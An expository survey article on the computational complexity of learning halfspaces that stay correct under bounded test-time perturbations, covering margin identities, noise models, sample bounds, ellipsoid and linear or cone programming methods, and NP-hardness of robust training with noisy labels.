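# The Computational Complexity of Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces

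## Halfspaces, adversarial perturbations and margins

A halfspace is a rule that sorts points into two classes by which side of a hyperplane they lie on. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the analogous flat surface in higher dimensions. A halfspace gives a point x the label sign(w·x), which is +1 or −1. The weight vector w has one weight for each of the d coordinates of x, and w·x is the sum of the coordinates, each multiplied by its weight. A boundary that misses the origin also needs a constant term, but one extra coordinate can absorb it, and most of the theory leaves it out. Halfspaces are also called linear classifiers or linear threshold functions. Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, one of the first learning algorithms, and the support vector machine of the 1990s both find a halfspace from labelled examples.

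When the labels are clean, a computer can find a good halfspace quickly. In the robust version of the problem, an adversary may move each test point a bounded distance after learning is over and before the halfspace classifies it. Researchers study how long a computer needs to find a halfspace that stays correct under such moves, and what must be true of the labels and the data for that time to be reasonable. Interest in the question grew out of work on neural networks. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, mentions that noise too faint to see can fool an image recognition system and that small stickers on traffic signs can fool a self-driving car. Halfspaces are far simpler than such networks, so researchers can prove theorems about both what is possible and what is not.

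### Perturbations at test time

The perturbation set U(x) contains the points to which the adversary may move a test input x. It can take many shapes, and some results in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) extend to rotations and translations of an image. Most work uses an ℓp ball, the set of all points within distance γ of x in the ℓp norm. In ℓ∞, the adversary may change every coordinate by up to γ. In ℓ2, it may move x a Euclidean distance of up to γ. In ℓ1, the absolute changes to the coordinates may sum to at most γ, so the adversary can change one coordinate by the full γ only if it leaves the others unchanged.

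The robust error of a classifier h is the probability, over a random labelled example (x, y), that U(x) contains some point z with h(z) ≠ y. If the adversary cannot move any point, this is the ordinary error. Otherwise it also counts correctly classified points that the adversary can move across the decision boundary. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, replace the halfspace with a function that outputs +1 on one side of a slab around the hyperplane, −1 on the other side, and a third value inside the slab that always counts as wrong. The ordinary error of this function equals the robust error of the original halfspace.

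"Robust learning" here means learning to withstand evasion attacks, which alter test inputs. The term also refers to learning under poisoning attacks, which corrupt a fraction of the training examples. The theory of learning from poisoned data goes back to work on malicious noise in the 1980s. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) lists efficient algorithms for halfspaces under malicious noise, all of which require the clean data to follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. In the evasion setting, the training inputs are drawn independently and the adversary alters only test inputs. Training labels may still be wrong, but test labels are wrong in the same way because both sets of examples come from the same distribution.

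### The margin identity

For many classifiers it is hard even to check whether a perturbation set contains a point that fools them. For a halfspace and an ℓp ball a short calculation settles the matter. Let the adversary move x to x + u, where the ℓp norm ‖u‖p is at most γ. The signed score y(w·x), which is positive when the halfspace is right, becomes

y(w·(x + u)) = y(w·x) + y(w·u).

The adversary controls only the last term. Hölder's inequality limits its size to ‖u‖p‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm in this bound is the dual norm of ℓp: ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals, and ℓ2 is its own. Some u in the ball always reaches the limit, with whichever sign the adversary wants, so the lowest score the adversary can force is y(w·x) − γ‖w‖q. If a point exactly on the hyperplane counts as an error, the adversary can make w misclassify (x, y) exactly when

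y(w·x) ≤ γ‖w‖q.

Dividing both sides by ‖w‖q makes the left side the signed distance from x to the hyperplane, measured in the adversary's norm. This distance is the margin of w on the example, and the adversary succeeds when it is at most γ.

Take w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and y = +1. The score is 3 + 4 = 7, which is positive, so the halfspace classifies x correctly. The distance the adversary must move x to change the prediction depends on the norm.

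| Norm that limits the adversary | Dual norm of w | Smallest successful perturbation | Where x lands |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 7/7 = 1 | (0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 7/5 = 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 | (1, −0.75) |

All three perturbed points have score zero. The ℓ∞ adversary lowers both coordinates by 1. The ℓ2 adversary moves the point in the direction opposite to w, and the ℓ1 adversary changes only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight. At γ = 1.2, the ℓ∞ adversary can cause this example to be misclassified, but the ℓ2 and ℓ1 adversaries cannot.

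The choice of norm matters more in high dimension. If all d weights have the same size, ‖w‖₁ is √d times ‖w‖₂. With 10,000 such weights, an ℓ∞ adversary can shift the score 100 times as far as an ℓ2 adversary with the same γ, while changing each coordinate by at most γ.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020), in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*, state the identity for a whole distribution. The robust error of w at radius γ equals the γ-margin error of w once w is divided by its dual norm, where the γ-margin error is the probability that a random example falls short of margin γ. Robust learning of halfspaces is therefore learning with a margin, a problem that dates back to the Perceptron, and much of what is known about one applies to the other. The radius is meaningful only relative to the size of the inputs, so the theory usually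 places all inputs in a ball of radius 1 and takes γ between 0 and 1.

The one difference in scoring is that a robust learner's halfspace must keep a distance from the data. In the older margin problem, only the benchmark halfspace has to do so, and the learner just has to predict labels well. Diakonikolas and colleagues noted this difference in 2019 and observed that their margin algorithms, with slightly different constants, also control the error at radius 0.99γ.

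### What counts as learning

Learning algorithms are usually judged in the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes it as one of the most studied models of classification. The learner receives independent labelled examples from an unknown distribution and must output a classifier whose error exceeds a stated target by at most ε. It may fail with a small probability τ, because the sample may be unrepresentative. The robust version replaces ordinary error with robust error. Unless otherwise stated, the guarantee must hold for every distribution of the inputs. A learner is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in d, 1/ε and the other problem parameters.

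A proper learner must output a halfspace, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote over many halfspaces. Both are measured against the best single halfspace. The distinction matters most for negative results, because a proof that no fast proper learner exists does not rule out a fast improper one.

The task's difficulty depends mainly on the source of wrong labels, about which the literature makes four different assumptions. In the realizable case, some halfspace has robust error zero, so every example has the correct label and lies more than γ from that halfspace's boundary. The learner must then reach robust error ε.

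Random classification noise starts with the same noiseless labels and flips each one independently with a fixed probability η below 1/2. Even the true halfspace then disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, so the target error becomes η + ε.

Under Massart noise, the probability that a label is flipped can vary from point to point and is unknown to the learner, but it never exceeds η. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, treat random noise as the special case in which this probability equals η everywhere. The lowest achievable error is the average flipping probability, which may be far below η. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, describe an equivalent game in which a fraction η of the examples is selected at random and an adversary decides which of the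 selected labels to corrupt. Designing algorithms is harder under Massart noise than under random noise, even though the adversary can only leave more labels intact, because the pattern of errors can depend on where the points lie.

The agnostic case makes no assumptions about the labels. The learner must achieve a robust error within ε of OPT, the lowest robust error that any halfspace achieves at radius γ.

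Suppose 1,000 training points all lie at least γ from a halfspace's boundary, and the noise level η is 0.1. Random noise flips about 100 labels, regardless of where the points lie. Massart noise might flip 10 percent of the labels in one region and none elsewhere. An agnostic adversary can look at the whole data set and then flip the 100 labels that do the most damage.

### How many examples are enough

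The number of examples a learner needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, lines in the plane can split three points (not all on one line) in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in every way. In d dimensions, halfspaces with a constant term have VC dimension d + 1, so the amount of data needed is not the main obstacle to learning them.

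An adversary could in principle raise the dimension, because the learner now has to control patterns of robust errors rather than patterns of labels. Cullina and colleagues proved that the dimension for halfspaces is still at most d + 1 if the adversary's allowed moves form a closed, convex set that is symmetric about zero, as every ℓp ball is. Their proof uses the margin. If each w has dual norm 1, the signed distance from an example to the hyperplane is a linear function of the d + 1 parameters, so the possible lists of distances for n examples lie in a space of dimension at most d + 1. If n is larger than d + 1, some nonzero list of coefficients c is perpendicular to that space, and we can choose its sign so that its entries sum to zero or more. If a halfspace were robustly right exactly where c is positive, subtracting γ from each of its distances and taking the inner product with c would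 give a positive number, because the signs agree. But c is perpendicular to the distances, so the inner product is −γ times the sum of the entries of c, which is at most zero. So no halfspace produces that pattern, and no set of more than d + 1 examples admits all patterns.

The dimension falls when the adversary can move points without limit in some directions. If the adversary can change one feature arbitrarily, it can force an error at every point for any halfspace that gives that feature nonzero weight, so the learner effectively has one fewer coordinate to use.

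Montasser and colleagues show that on the order of (d + log(1/τ))/ε² examples suffice for all halfspaces simultaneously to have robust training error within ε of their true robust error. A learner can then use robust empirical risk minimization (robust ERM), which finds the halfspace with the fewest training points that an allowed perturbation can cause it to misclassify.

With a margin in ℓ2, the number of examples needed can be independent of the dimension. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that about 1/(ε²γ²) examples are sufficient and necessary in the agnostic case. For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 40,000 examples, up to a constant factor. With clean labels, the number is 1/(εγ²), or 2,000 for the same γ and ε.

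Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the last gap in this line of work, and their bound shows where the two figures come from. Let L be the fraction of n training points on which a halfspace has margin at most γ. Its ordinary error on new data exceeds L by at most a constant times

√(L·ln(e/L)/(γ²n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n),

plus terms for the chance of an unlucky sample. When L is zero only the second term remains, and the excess shrinks roughly like 1/(γ²n). When L is a fixed fraction the first term dominates, and the excess shrinks only like 1/(γ√n). Setting each expression equal to ε and solving for n gives the clean figure and the agnostic one, up to logarithms.

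These dimension-free counts bound the ordinary error but not the robust error at exactly radius γ. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020) studied data that some halfspace classifies with zero robust error and that have a large ℓ2 margin relative to their spread. They showed that for every learning algorithm there is such a distribution on which the expected robust error after n examples is at least of order d/n, while the ordinary error of the maximum-margin halfspace falls like 1/n. To place the boundary precisely enough, a learner has to see examples close to the edge of the zone where the boundary may lie, which takes many examples in high dimensions. If the data are separable with a margin sufficiently larger than γ, the dependence on d disappears. Even in the bad case, the number of examples needed is only proportional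 to d, which an efficient algorithm can handle.

### Computing time and two relaxations

The remaining difficulty is the time needed to find the halfspace. With noisy labels, a learner using robust ERM must choose which training points to allow robust errors on. By the VC bound, halfspaces can produce up to roughly m^(d+1) patterns of robust errors on m points in d dimensions. For 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this bound is about 10^404, so trying the patterns one by one is infeasible.

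Complexity theory studies whether a cleverer method exists, and its main tool here is NP-hardness. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The classic example, as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. In October 2026, AI systems found an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs faster than exponential time, but nobody has found a polynomial-time one.

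Exact agnostic learning of robust halfspaces runs into this barrier, so researchers relax the goal in two ways. Diakonikolas and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, ask for a halfspace that satisfies

robust error at radius (1−ν)γ ≤ α·OPT + ε,

where OPT still refers to the full radius γ. The radius slack ν lies between 0 and 1, and the approximation ratio α is at least 1. Setting ν = 0 and α = 1 gives back the original problem.

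The slack ν affects points whose margin lies between (1−ν)γ and γ, which count as errors for the benchmark halfspace but not for the learner. In the worked example, the point's ℓ2 margin was 1.4, so it counts as an error for the benchmark at γ = 1.5. With ν = 0.1, the learner is evaluated only at radius 1.35, where the same halfspace makes no error on the point. Without the slack, the problem remains NP-hard for a proper learner in the agnostic case, where labels may be wrong in any way.

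The ratio α allows the learner's error to exceed OPT. If OPT is 5 percent and α is 1.01, the learner may err on 5.05 percent of examples plus ε, which is hardly worse. Larger ratios help only when OPT is small. If OPT is 30 percent and α is 2, the guarantee permits an error of 60 percent, which is useless for a problem with two labels.

Slack is also needed for dimension-free robust learning. For a fixed ℓp norm with p between 2 and infinity, the algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs on the order of p/(ε²ν²γ²) examples to learn a halfspace that is robust at the reduced radius. For ℓ∞, log d replaces the factor p, so the number of examples grows logarithmically with the dimension d.

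## Learning when some halfspace is perfectly robust

In the realizable case, some halfspace is robustly correct on every training example, so robust ERM does not have to give up any points. The learner has to find a weight vector w with

y(w·z) > 0 for every training example (x, y) and every z in U(x).

Without an adversary there is one such inequality per example, and linear programming, the standard method for systems of linear inequalities, finds a solution in polynomial time. With an adversary, each example contributes one inequality for every point in U(x), which usually contains infinitely many points. Pranjal Awasthi, Abhratanil Dutta and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan gave an efficient algorithm for ℓ∞ perturbations in 2019. A year later Montasser and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm exists whenever the perturbation sets have an efficient separation oracle. A separation oracle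 takes a point and either confirms that it lies in a given convex set or returns a hyperplane that separates it from the set.

### Certifiers and cutting planes

The proof starts from the shape of the solution set. Suppose that w₁ and w₂ are both robustly correct on every example, and let w = αw₁ + (1−α)w₂ for some α between 0 and 1. For any allowed perturbation z,

y(w·z) = α·y(w₁·z) + (1−α)·y(w₂·z).

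Neither term on the right is negative and at least one is positive, so w is also robustly correct. The solution set is therefore convex, and fast methods exist for finding a point in a convex set, even when infinitely many inequalities define it.

These methods need a way to test a candidate w, called a certifier. It takes a halfspace and one example, and either confirms that no allowed perturbation makes the halfspace misclassify the example or returns one that does. For an ℓp ball, the margin calculation already provides a certifier, because it identifies the most damaging perturbation, which is the only one that needs checking.

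The learner can also use a failed test to narrow its search. If the certifier returns a z with y(w·z) ≤ 0, every solution w′ must satisfy y(w′·z) > 0. In the space of weight vectors, this inequality describes one side of a hyperplane. All solutions lie on that side and the rejected w does not, so the learner can use the hyperplane as a cutting plane and discard everything on the other side.

Take three examples in the plane: (4, 1) with label +1, (−1, −2) with label −1, and (1, −5) with label −1. Let the adversary change each coordinate by up to 1.5, and let the candidate be w = (1, 0), so that a point's score is its first coordinate. The first example has score 4, which the adversary can lower only to 2.5. The second has score −1, which matches its label, but the adversary can move the point to (0.5, −2), where the score is +0.5. Any robust halfspace must give this perturbed point a negative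 score, so 0.5w₁ − 2w₂ < 0, or w₂ > w₁/4, which rules out half of the plane of possible weight vectors.

The ellipsoid method repeats this step. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solutions and tests its centre. If the test fails, it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and encloses the remaining half in a new ellipsoid. In d dimensions, the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))) each time.

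The number of rounds depends on how small the solution set can be, which depends on b, a bound on the number of bits needed to write down the examples, perturbations and solutions. Roughly, the search starts from a ball of radius 2^b and can stop once the volume falls below that of a ball of radius 2^(−b). The ratio of the two volumes is 2^(2bd), so about 2.8·d(d+1)·b rounds are enough. Montasser and colleagues state the bound as O(d²b) oracle calls, plus O(d⁴b) time for arithmetic outside those calls. For 100 features and 64 bits, d²b is 640,000. The learner may have to run the certifier on all m training examples in each round, so the total time is polynomial in m, d and b.

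For less regular perturbation sets, there may be no formula for the worst perturbation, and the learner has to build a certifier from the separation oracle. The points that w misclassifies form a convex halfspace, so the perturbations in U(x) that w misclassifies form the intersection of two convex sets. The learner runs the ellipsoid method a second time, over inputs instead of weight vectors, and either finds a point in this intersection or establishes that it is empty. The separation oracle supplies the cut if a query point lies outside U(x), and w supplies it if the point lies inside U(x) but is correctly classified.

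For ℓp balls, the VC bound of d + 1 ensures that, given enough samples, a halfspace with zero robust error on the training set also has low robust error on new data with high probability. The procedure is therefore an efficient, proper robust PAC learner.

### Perturbation sets that are not convex

The argument used the convexity of U(x) only to build the certifier, and convexity is not needed even there. The convex hull of U(x) consists of all weighted averages of its points. Since w·z is linear in z, the score of an average is the average of the scores, which is positive if all the scores are positive. A halfspace that is correct on all of U(x) is therefore correct on its hull, so the learner can replace U(x) with the hull and needs a separation oracle only for the hull.

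Rotations are a practical case. As an image rotates, its vector of pixel values traces a curve that is far from convex. If the adversary can choose among 41 angles and 25 small shifts, U(x) contains 1,025 points, and the certifier computes a score for each. For a continuous range of angles, the certifier has to find the lowest score along the curve.

Unions of perturbation sets are just as easy to handle. If the adversary may use either an ℓ∞ perturbation or a rotation, a halfspace is robust exactly when it is robust to both, so the certifier runs both tests and their running times add. If the adversary may combine an ℓ∞ perturbation of size γ₁ with an ℓ2 perturbation of size γ₂, the two reductions in score add, and the condition becomes y(w·x) > γ₁‖w‖₁ + γ₂‖w‖₂.

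The same observation extends the method to classifiers with curved boundaries. Let φ be a feature map, a function that computes new features from the original ones, and let the classifier be sign(w·φ(x)). Even if U(x) is convex, its image φ(U(x)) may not be. For example, if φ(t) = (t, t²) and the adversary can move t anywhere between 0 and 2, the image is an arc of a parabola. The convex hull of this arc is the region between the arc and its chord, where t² ≤ s ≤ 2t, so two comparisons decide whether a point (t, s) belongs to it. Montasser and colleagues point out that in such cases the learner needs only an efficient oracle for the hull of φ(U(x)).

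The guarantee for new data is weaker here, because the VC bound of d + 1 covers only symmetric convex perturbations added to x. For finite lists, a counting argument gives a bound instead. If each U(x) has at most K points, then n examples involve at most nK points, which halfspaces can label in at most about (nK)^(d+1) ways. All 2^n patterns of robust errors are therefore possible only if n is at most of order d·log K. With 1,025 versions of each image, log₂ K is about 10, so the learner may need up to roughly ten times as much data.

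### What it takes to compute the robust loss

Montasser and colleagues also proved a converse. If a procedure can efficiently compute the robust loss of any halfspace on an example, then U(x) has an efficient approximate separation oracle. The robust loss is 1 if some allowed perturbation makes the halfspace misclassify the example, and 0 otherwise.

To see why, fix x with label +1 and consider halfspaces with a constant term c, which give a point z the score w·z + c. The loss is 0 exactly when all of U(x) lies on the positive side. The pairs (w, c) for which this happens form a convex set K, so the procedure tests membership in K. A 2018 method by Yin Tat Lee, Aaron Sidford and Santosh Vempala converts such a test into an approximate separation oracle for K by probing points near the boundary of K.

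For any point z, the ellipsoid method searches K for a halfspace that gives z a score of at most −δ/2, where δ is the desired accuracy. If it finds one, that halfspace separates z from U(x). If none exists, z lies within δ of U(x), because a hyperplane can separate a convex set from any point farther than δ away, with a distance of at least δ/2 on each side. The running time is polynomial in d, b, log(1/δ) and the logarithm of the radius of a ball that contains U(x). For halfspaces, evaluating robustness and separating points from the perturbation set are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors and a small approximation error.

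Some perturbation sets are easy to describe but have no efficient oracle unless P = NP. Suppose n items are split into two groups. The input has one coordinate for each pair of items, equal to 1 if the two are in different groups and 0 otherwise. The adversary may regroup the items in any way. For three items, U(x) has four points: (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). For 50 items, it has 2^49 points, or about 560 trillion.

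Suppose some pairs of items are linked, and the halfspace gives weight −1 to every linked pair and weight 0 to every other pair, with a constant term of k − ½. Its score is k − ½ minus the number of linked pairs that the grouping separates. The adversary can make the score negative exactly when some grouping separates at least k linked pairs. Deciding whether such a grouping exists is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient separation oracle for the hull of U(x) would give an efficient certifier and therefore a polynomial-time algorithm for maximum cut.

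The converse does not rule out learning without an oracle, since a learner may find a robust halfspace without evaluating every other one. In the grouping example, the learner could assume a stronger adversary that can set each coordinate to any value between 0 and 1. Finding a halfspace that withstands this adversary is easy, and any such halfspace also withstands regrouping. The approach fails if none of the halfspaces that withstand regrouping also withstand the stronger adversary. With three items, for example, the stronger adversary can reach (1, 1, 1), but regrouping cannot, because two groups can never keep all three items apart. Awasthi and colleagues proved a stronger kind of hardness for quadratic classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations, showing that learning itself is intractable under a standard assumption.

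### Linear and second-order cone programs

For the common norms the learner does not need the ellipsoid method. The margin identity replaces the infinitely many inequalities for each example with one, y(w·x) > γ‖w‖q. Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the halfspace, so the learner can scale w until the gap is at least 1:

y(w·x) − γ‖w‖q ≥ 1 for every training example.

Against an ℓ∞ adversary, the dual norm is ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|. Absolute values are not linear, but a new variable uⱼ with −uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ is always at least |wⱼ|, and the sum of these variables can take the place of the norm. For the three examples above and γ = 1.5, the linear program is

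4w₁ + w₂ − 1.5(u₁ + u₂) ≥ 1
w₁ + 2w₂ − 1.5(u₁ + u₂) ≥ 1
−w₁ + 5w₂ − 1.5(u₁ + u₂) ≥ 1
−u₁ ≤ w₁ ≤ u₁ and −u₂ ≤ w₂ ≤ u₂.

One solution is w = (1, 3) with u = (1, 3), which makes the first three left-hand sides 1, 1 and 8. In general the program has 2d variables and m + 2d constraints, counting the two bounds on each weight separately.

If γ rises to 2, the program has no solution. Adding a quarter of the first inequality to three quarters of the second gives 1.75(w₁ + w₂) − 2(u₁ + u₂) ≥ 1. But w₁ + w₂ is at most u₁ + u₂, so the left-hand side cannot be positive.

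Against an ℓ1 adversary the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and a single new variable t with −t ≤ wⱼ ≤ t for every j is enough. At γ = 2 the constraints for the three examples are

4w₁ + w₂ − 2t ≥ 1
w₁ + 2w₂ − 2t ≥ 1
−w₁ + 5w₂ − 2t ≥ 1,

and w = (1, 1) with t = 1 satisfies them with left-hand sides 3, 1 and 2.

Against an ℓ2 adversary, the constraints for the examples have the same form, but t must now satisfy √(w₁² + w₂²) ≤ t. The points (w₁, w₂, t) satisfying this form a round cone. A problem with linear constraints and cones of this kind is a second-order cone program, which interior point methods solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. For γ = 2, one solution is w = (2, 4) with t = √20 ≈ 4.47, and the left-hand sides of the example constraints are about 3.06, 1.06 and 9.06.

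The learner can also look for the halfspace that tolerates the largest radius, by fixing the dual norm of w at 1 or less and maximizing the smallest signed score. In the ℓ2 case this is the support vector machine for separable data. The best halfspace depends on the norm:

| Adversary's norm | Best w | Signed scores on the three examples | Dual norm of w | Upper limit on the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
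| ℓ∞ | (1, 3) | 7, 7, 14 | 4 | 7/4 = 1.75 |
| ℓ2 | (1, 2) | 6, 5, 9 | √5 | 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 |
| ℓ1 | (1, 1) | 5, 3, 4 | 1 | 3/1 = 3 |

A halfspace trained against one type of perturbation may fail against another. Suppose the adversary can use either an ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1.5 or an ℓ1 perturbation of size 2.5. The best ℓ∞ halfspace, (1, 3), fails because an ℓ1 perturbation can lower its score by 2.5 × 3 = 7.5, more than its score of 7 on each of the first two examples. The best ℓ1 halfspace, (1, 1), fails because an ℓ∞ perturbation can lower its score on the second example from 3 to 0. A learner that imposes both sets of constraints can find w = (2, 3), whose scores of 11, 8 and 13 stay positive because either perturbation lowers them by at most 7.5.

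### The length of the numbers

The bound for the ellipsoid method grows with b, the number of bits. If every coordinate in a data set has a hundred times as many digits, the method may need a hundred times as many rounds, even with the same number of examples and features. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2020 that, even without an adversary, this dependence is unavoidable unless linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm.

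In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons is polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, regardless of how long those numbers are. The definition in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) also requires that intermediate numbers do not become too long. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, and Narendra Karmarkar introduced interior point methods in 1984, but the number of operations in both grows with b. Stephen Smale included finding a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and Dadush and colleagues still described it as an outstanding open question on 20 October 2026. They also cited a result showing that no method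 following a smooth path through the interior of the feasible region, as standard interior point methods do, can be strongly polynomial on all linear programs.

OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm five weeks later, on 24 November. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists it among three advances on linear programming and related problems, and *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) says it resolves one of the two big open problems in optimization. The algorithm is deterministic, according to *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI formalized the paper's key claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

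This result applies directly to robust halfspaces wherever the learning problem is a linear program. Against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 adversaries, a learner can now find a perfectly robust halfspace, or establish that none exists, in a number of operations polynomial in m and d alone. The same holds if the adversary chooses from an explicit list of perturbations, with the length of the list as a third parameter. The exception that Montasser and colleagues allowed for in 2020 now holds for these problems.

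The practical gain is small. In 1986, Éva Tardos found an algorithm that is strongly polynomial when the coefficients multiplying the variables are integers of moderate size. In the robust programs, these coefficients are the data and γ. For images with pixel values from 0 to 255 and a whole-number γ on the same scale, no coefficient exceeds 255, so Tardos's algorithm is enough. The new result matters for data whose coordinates have many digits.

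It does not settle the ℓ2 problem at the exact radius, because the cone constraint is not linear. In the worked example all the data are whole numbers, yet the largest tolerable radius is √5, which no finite sequence of the four arithmetic operations can produce from them. If the radius has some slack, a linear approximation of the cone is enough. Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski showed in 2001 that about d·log(1/ν) linear constraints, with some extra variables, can approximate the cone to within a factor of 1 + ν. Replacing the cone with this approximation gives a linear program. If some halfspace is perfectly robust at radius γ, the program has a solution, and every solution is robust at radius (1−ν)γ. The new algorithm therefore handles ℓ2 perturbations with radius slack, using a number of operations polynomial in m, d and log(1/ν).

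It also does not cover perturbation sets that the learner can access only through a separation oracle. In that case there is no finite list of inequalities to give the algorithm, so the O(d²b) bound for the ellipsoid method still applies.

Faster linear programming also doesn't help when some labels are wrong. Suppose the three examples above are joined by a fourth, the point (2, 2) with label −1. This example requires w₁ + w₂ < 0, but a quarter of the first example's inequality plus three quarters of the second's gives w₁ + w₂ > 0. So no halfspace through the origin fits all four examples, even with γ = 0. A linear programming algorithm can detect this and identify the three conflicting examples, but it cannot determine which of them is mislabeled.

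## Why minimizing robust training error with noisy labels is NP-hard

When some labels are wrong, robust ERM requires choosing which examples to ignore. If those examples were known, we could delete them and fit the rest with a linear program.

The four examples at the end of the previous section show what can go wrong when an algorithm isn't told which labels are noisy. The point (4, 1) has label +1, and (−1, −2), (1, −5) and (2, 2) have label −1. Suppose the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. No halfspace is robustly correct on all four examples, but two very different halfspaces each fail on only one example. The table gives their ℓ∞ margins and those of a third halfspace.

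| w | (4, 1) | (−1, −2) | (1, −5) | (2, 2) | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.5 | −2 | 1 |
| (−4, 3) | −1.86 | 0.29 | 2.71 | 0.29 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.67 | 1 | 3.67 | −0.67 | 2 |

The third weight vector is the sum of the first two, divided by 3. With clean labels, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. Here the two best halfspaces fail on different examples, and the one between them fails on both, so the set of best halfspaces is no longer convex.

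Cutting planes fail for the same reason. When w fails on an example, the learner cannot determine whether to change w or ignore the example. Suppose the learner tests w = (−1, 2), which fails on (4, 1) and (2, 2). A cut based on (2, 2) discards (1, 3), and a cut based on (4, 1) discards (−4, 3).

In the plane, a computer can minimize robust training error by checking every case. As w rotates through a full circle, each example switches between robustly correct and incorrect at most twice, so m examples produce at most 2m cases. The hardness results concern high dimensions, where checking every case is infeasible.

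### Radius zero

At γ = 0, robust ERM is the classical problem of minimizing disagreements, which asks for the halfspace that misclassifies the fewest training examples. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, traces its NP-hardness to Richard Karp's early paper on NP-hard problems. In 1997 Sanjeev Arora, László Babai, Jacques Stern and Z. Sweedyk proved that approximate solutions are also hard to find. For any constant α, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish training sets on which some halfspace has error at most ε from those on which every halfspace has error above α·ε, so none can guarantee an error within a constant factor of the minimum, even a factor of 100.

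Two 2006 papers, one by Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra and the other by Vitaly Feldman, Parikshit Gopalan, Subhash Khot and Ashok Kumar Ponnuswami, proved a stronger result. For any small constant δ, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on a fraction ½ + δ of the examples, even if some halfspace is right on a fraction 1 − δ. Getting half right is easy, because if w is wrong on more than half of the examples, −w is right on more than half. So if 1 percent of the labels are wrong, a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a halfspace may be unable to guarantee 51 percent accuracy. Feldman and colleagues also let δ shrink as the dimension grows, but they had to assume that NP-hard problems cannot be solved even in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

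These results about training sets carry over to learning. Given a list of m examples, one can run a learner on random draws from the list with ε below 1/m. With α = 1, a proper learner must then return a halfspace with the fewest possible errors on the list. Because the draws are random, an efficient learner would give an efficient randomized algorithm for an NP-hard problem, so the assumption changes from P ≠ NP to NP ≠ RP, where RP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with one-sided error.

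### A fixed positive radius

In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that a positive radius alone does not make the problem easier for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.5. It might have helped because hard training sets at radius zero may contain points extremely close to the best hyperplane, and points within γ of the benchmark halfspace's boundary count as errors.

The reduction starts from a training set of m examples that is hard at radius zero, with all coordinates between −1 and 1. It appends each label y to its input x as an extra coordinate, then adds slightly more than αm copies of a new example, (1, …, 1, 0), with label +1.

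Scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. An example then withstands the adversary if its signed score exceeds 0.5. (In this proof, a positive example with a score of exactly 0.5 also passes.) Let v be the weight on the new coordinate and w the other weights. The signed score of an original example is now

y(w·x + v·y) = y(w·x) + v,

because y² = 1. If v = 0.5, the appended label adds exactly as much as the adversary can take away. The example passes when y(w·x) > 0, which is the condition at radius zero.

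Without the added copies, a larger v would make the problem trivial. With v = 1 and all other weights zero, the halfspace predicts the label from the last coordinate alone and has margin 1 on every original example. The copies have 0 as their last coordinate, so their score is the sum of the other weights, which is at most 1 − v. If v is above 0.5, every copy fails, and the copies outnumber the original examples by more than α to 1. If v is at most 0.5, an original example can pass only if w already classified it correctly at radius zero. The halfspace therefore makes at least as many robust errors on the new set as w makes ordinary errors on the old one.

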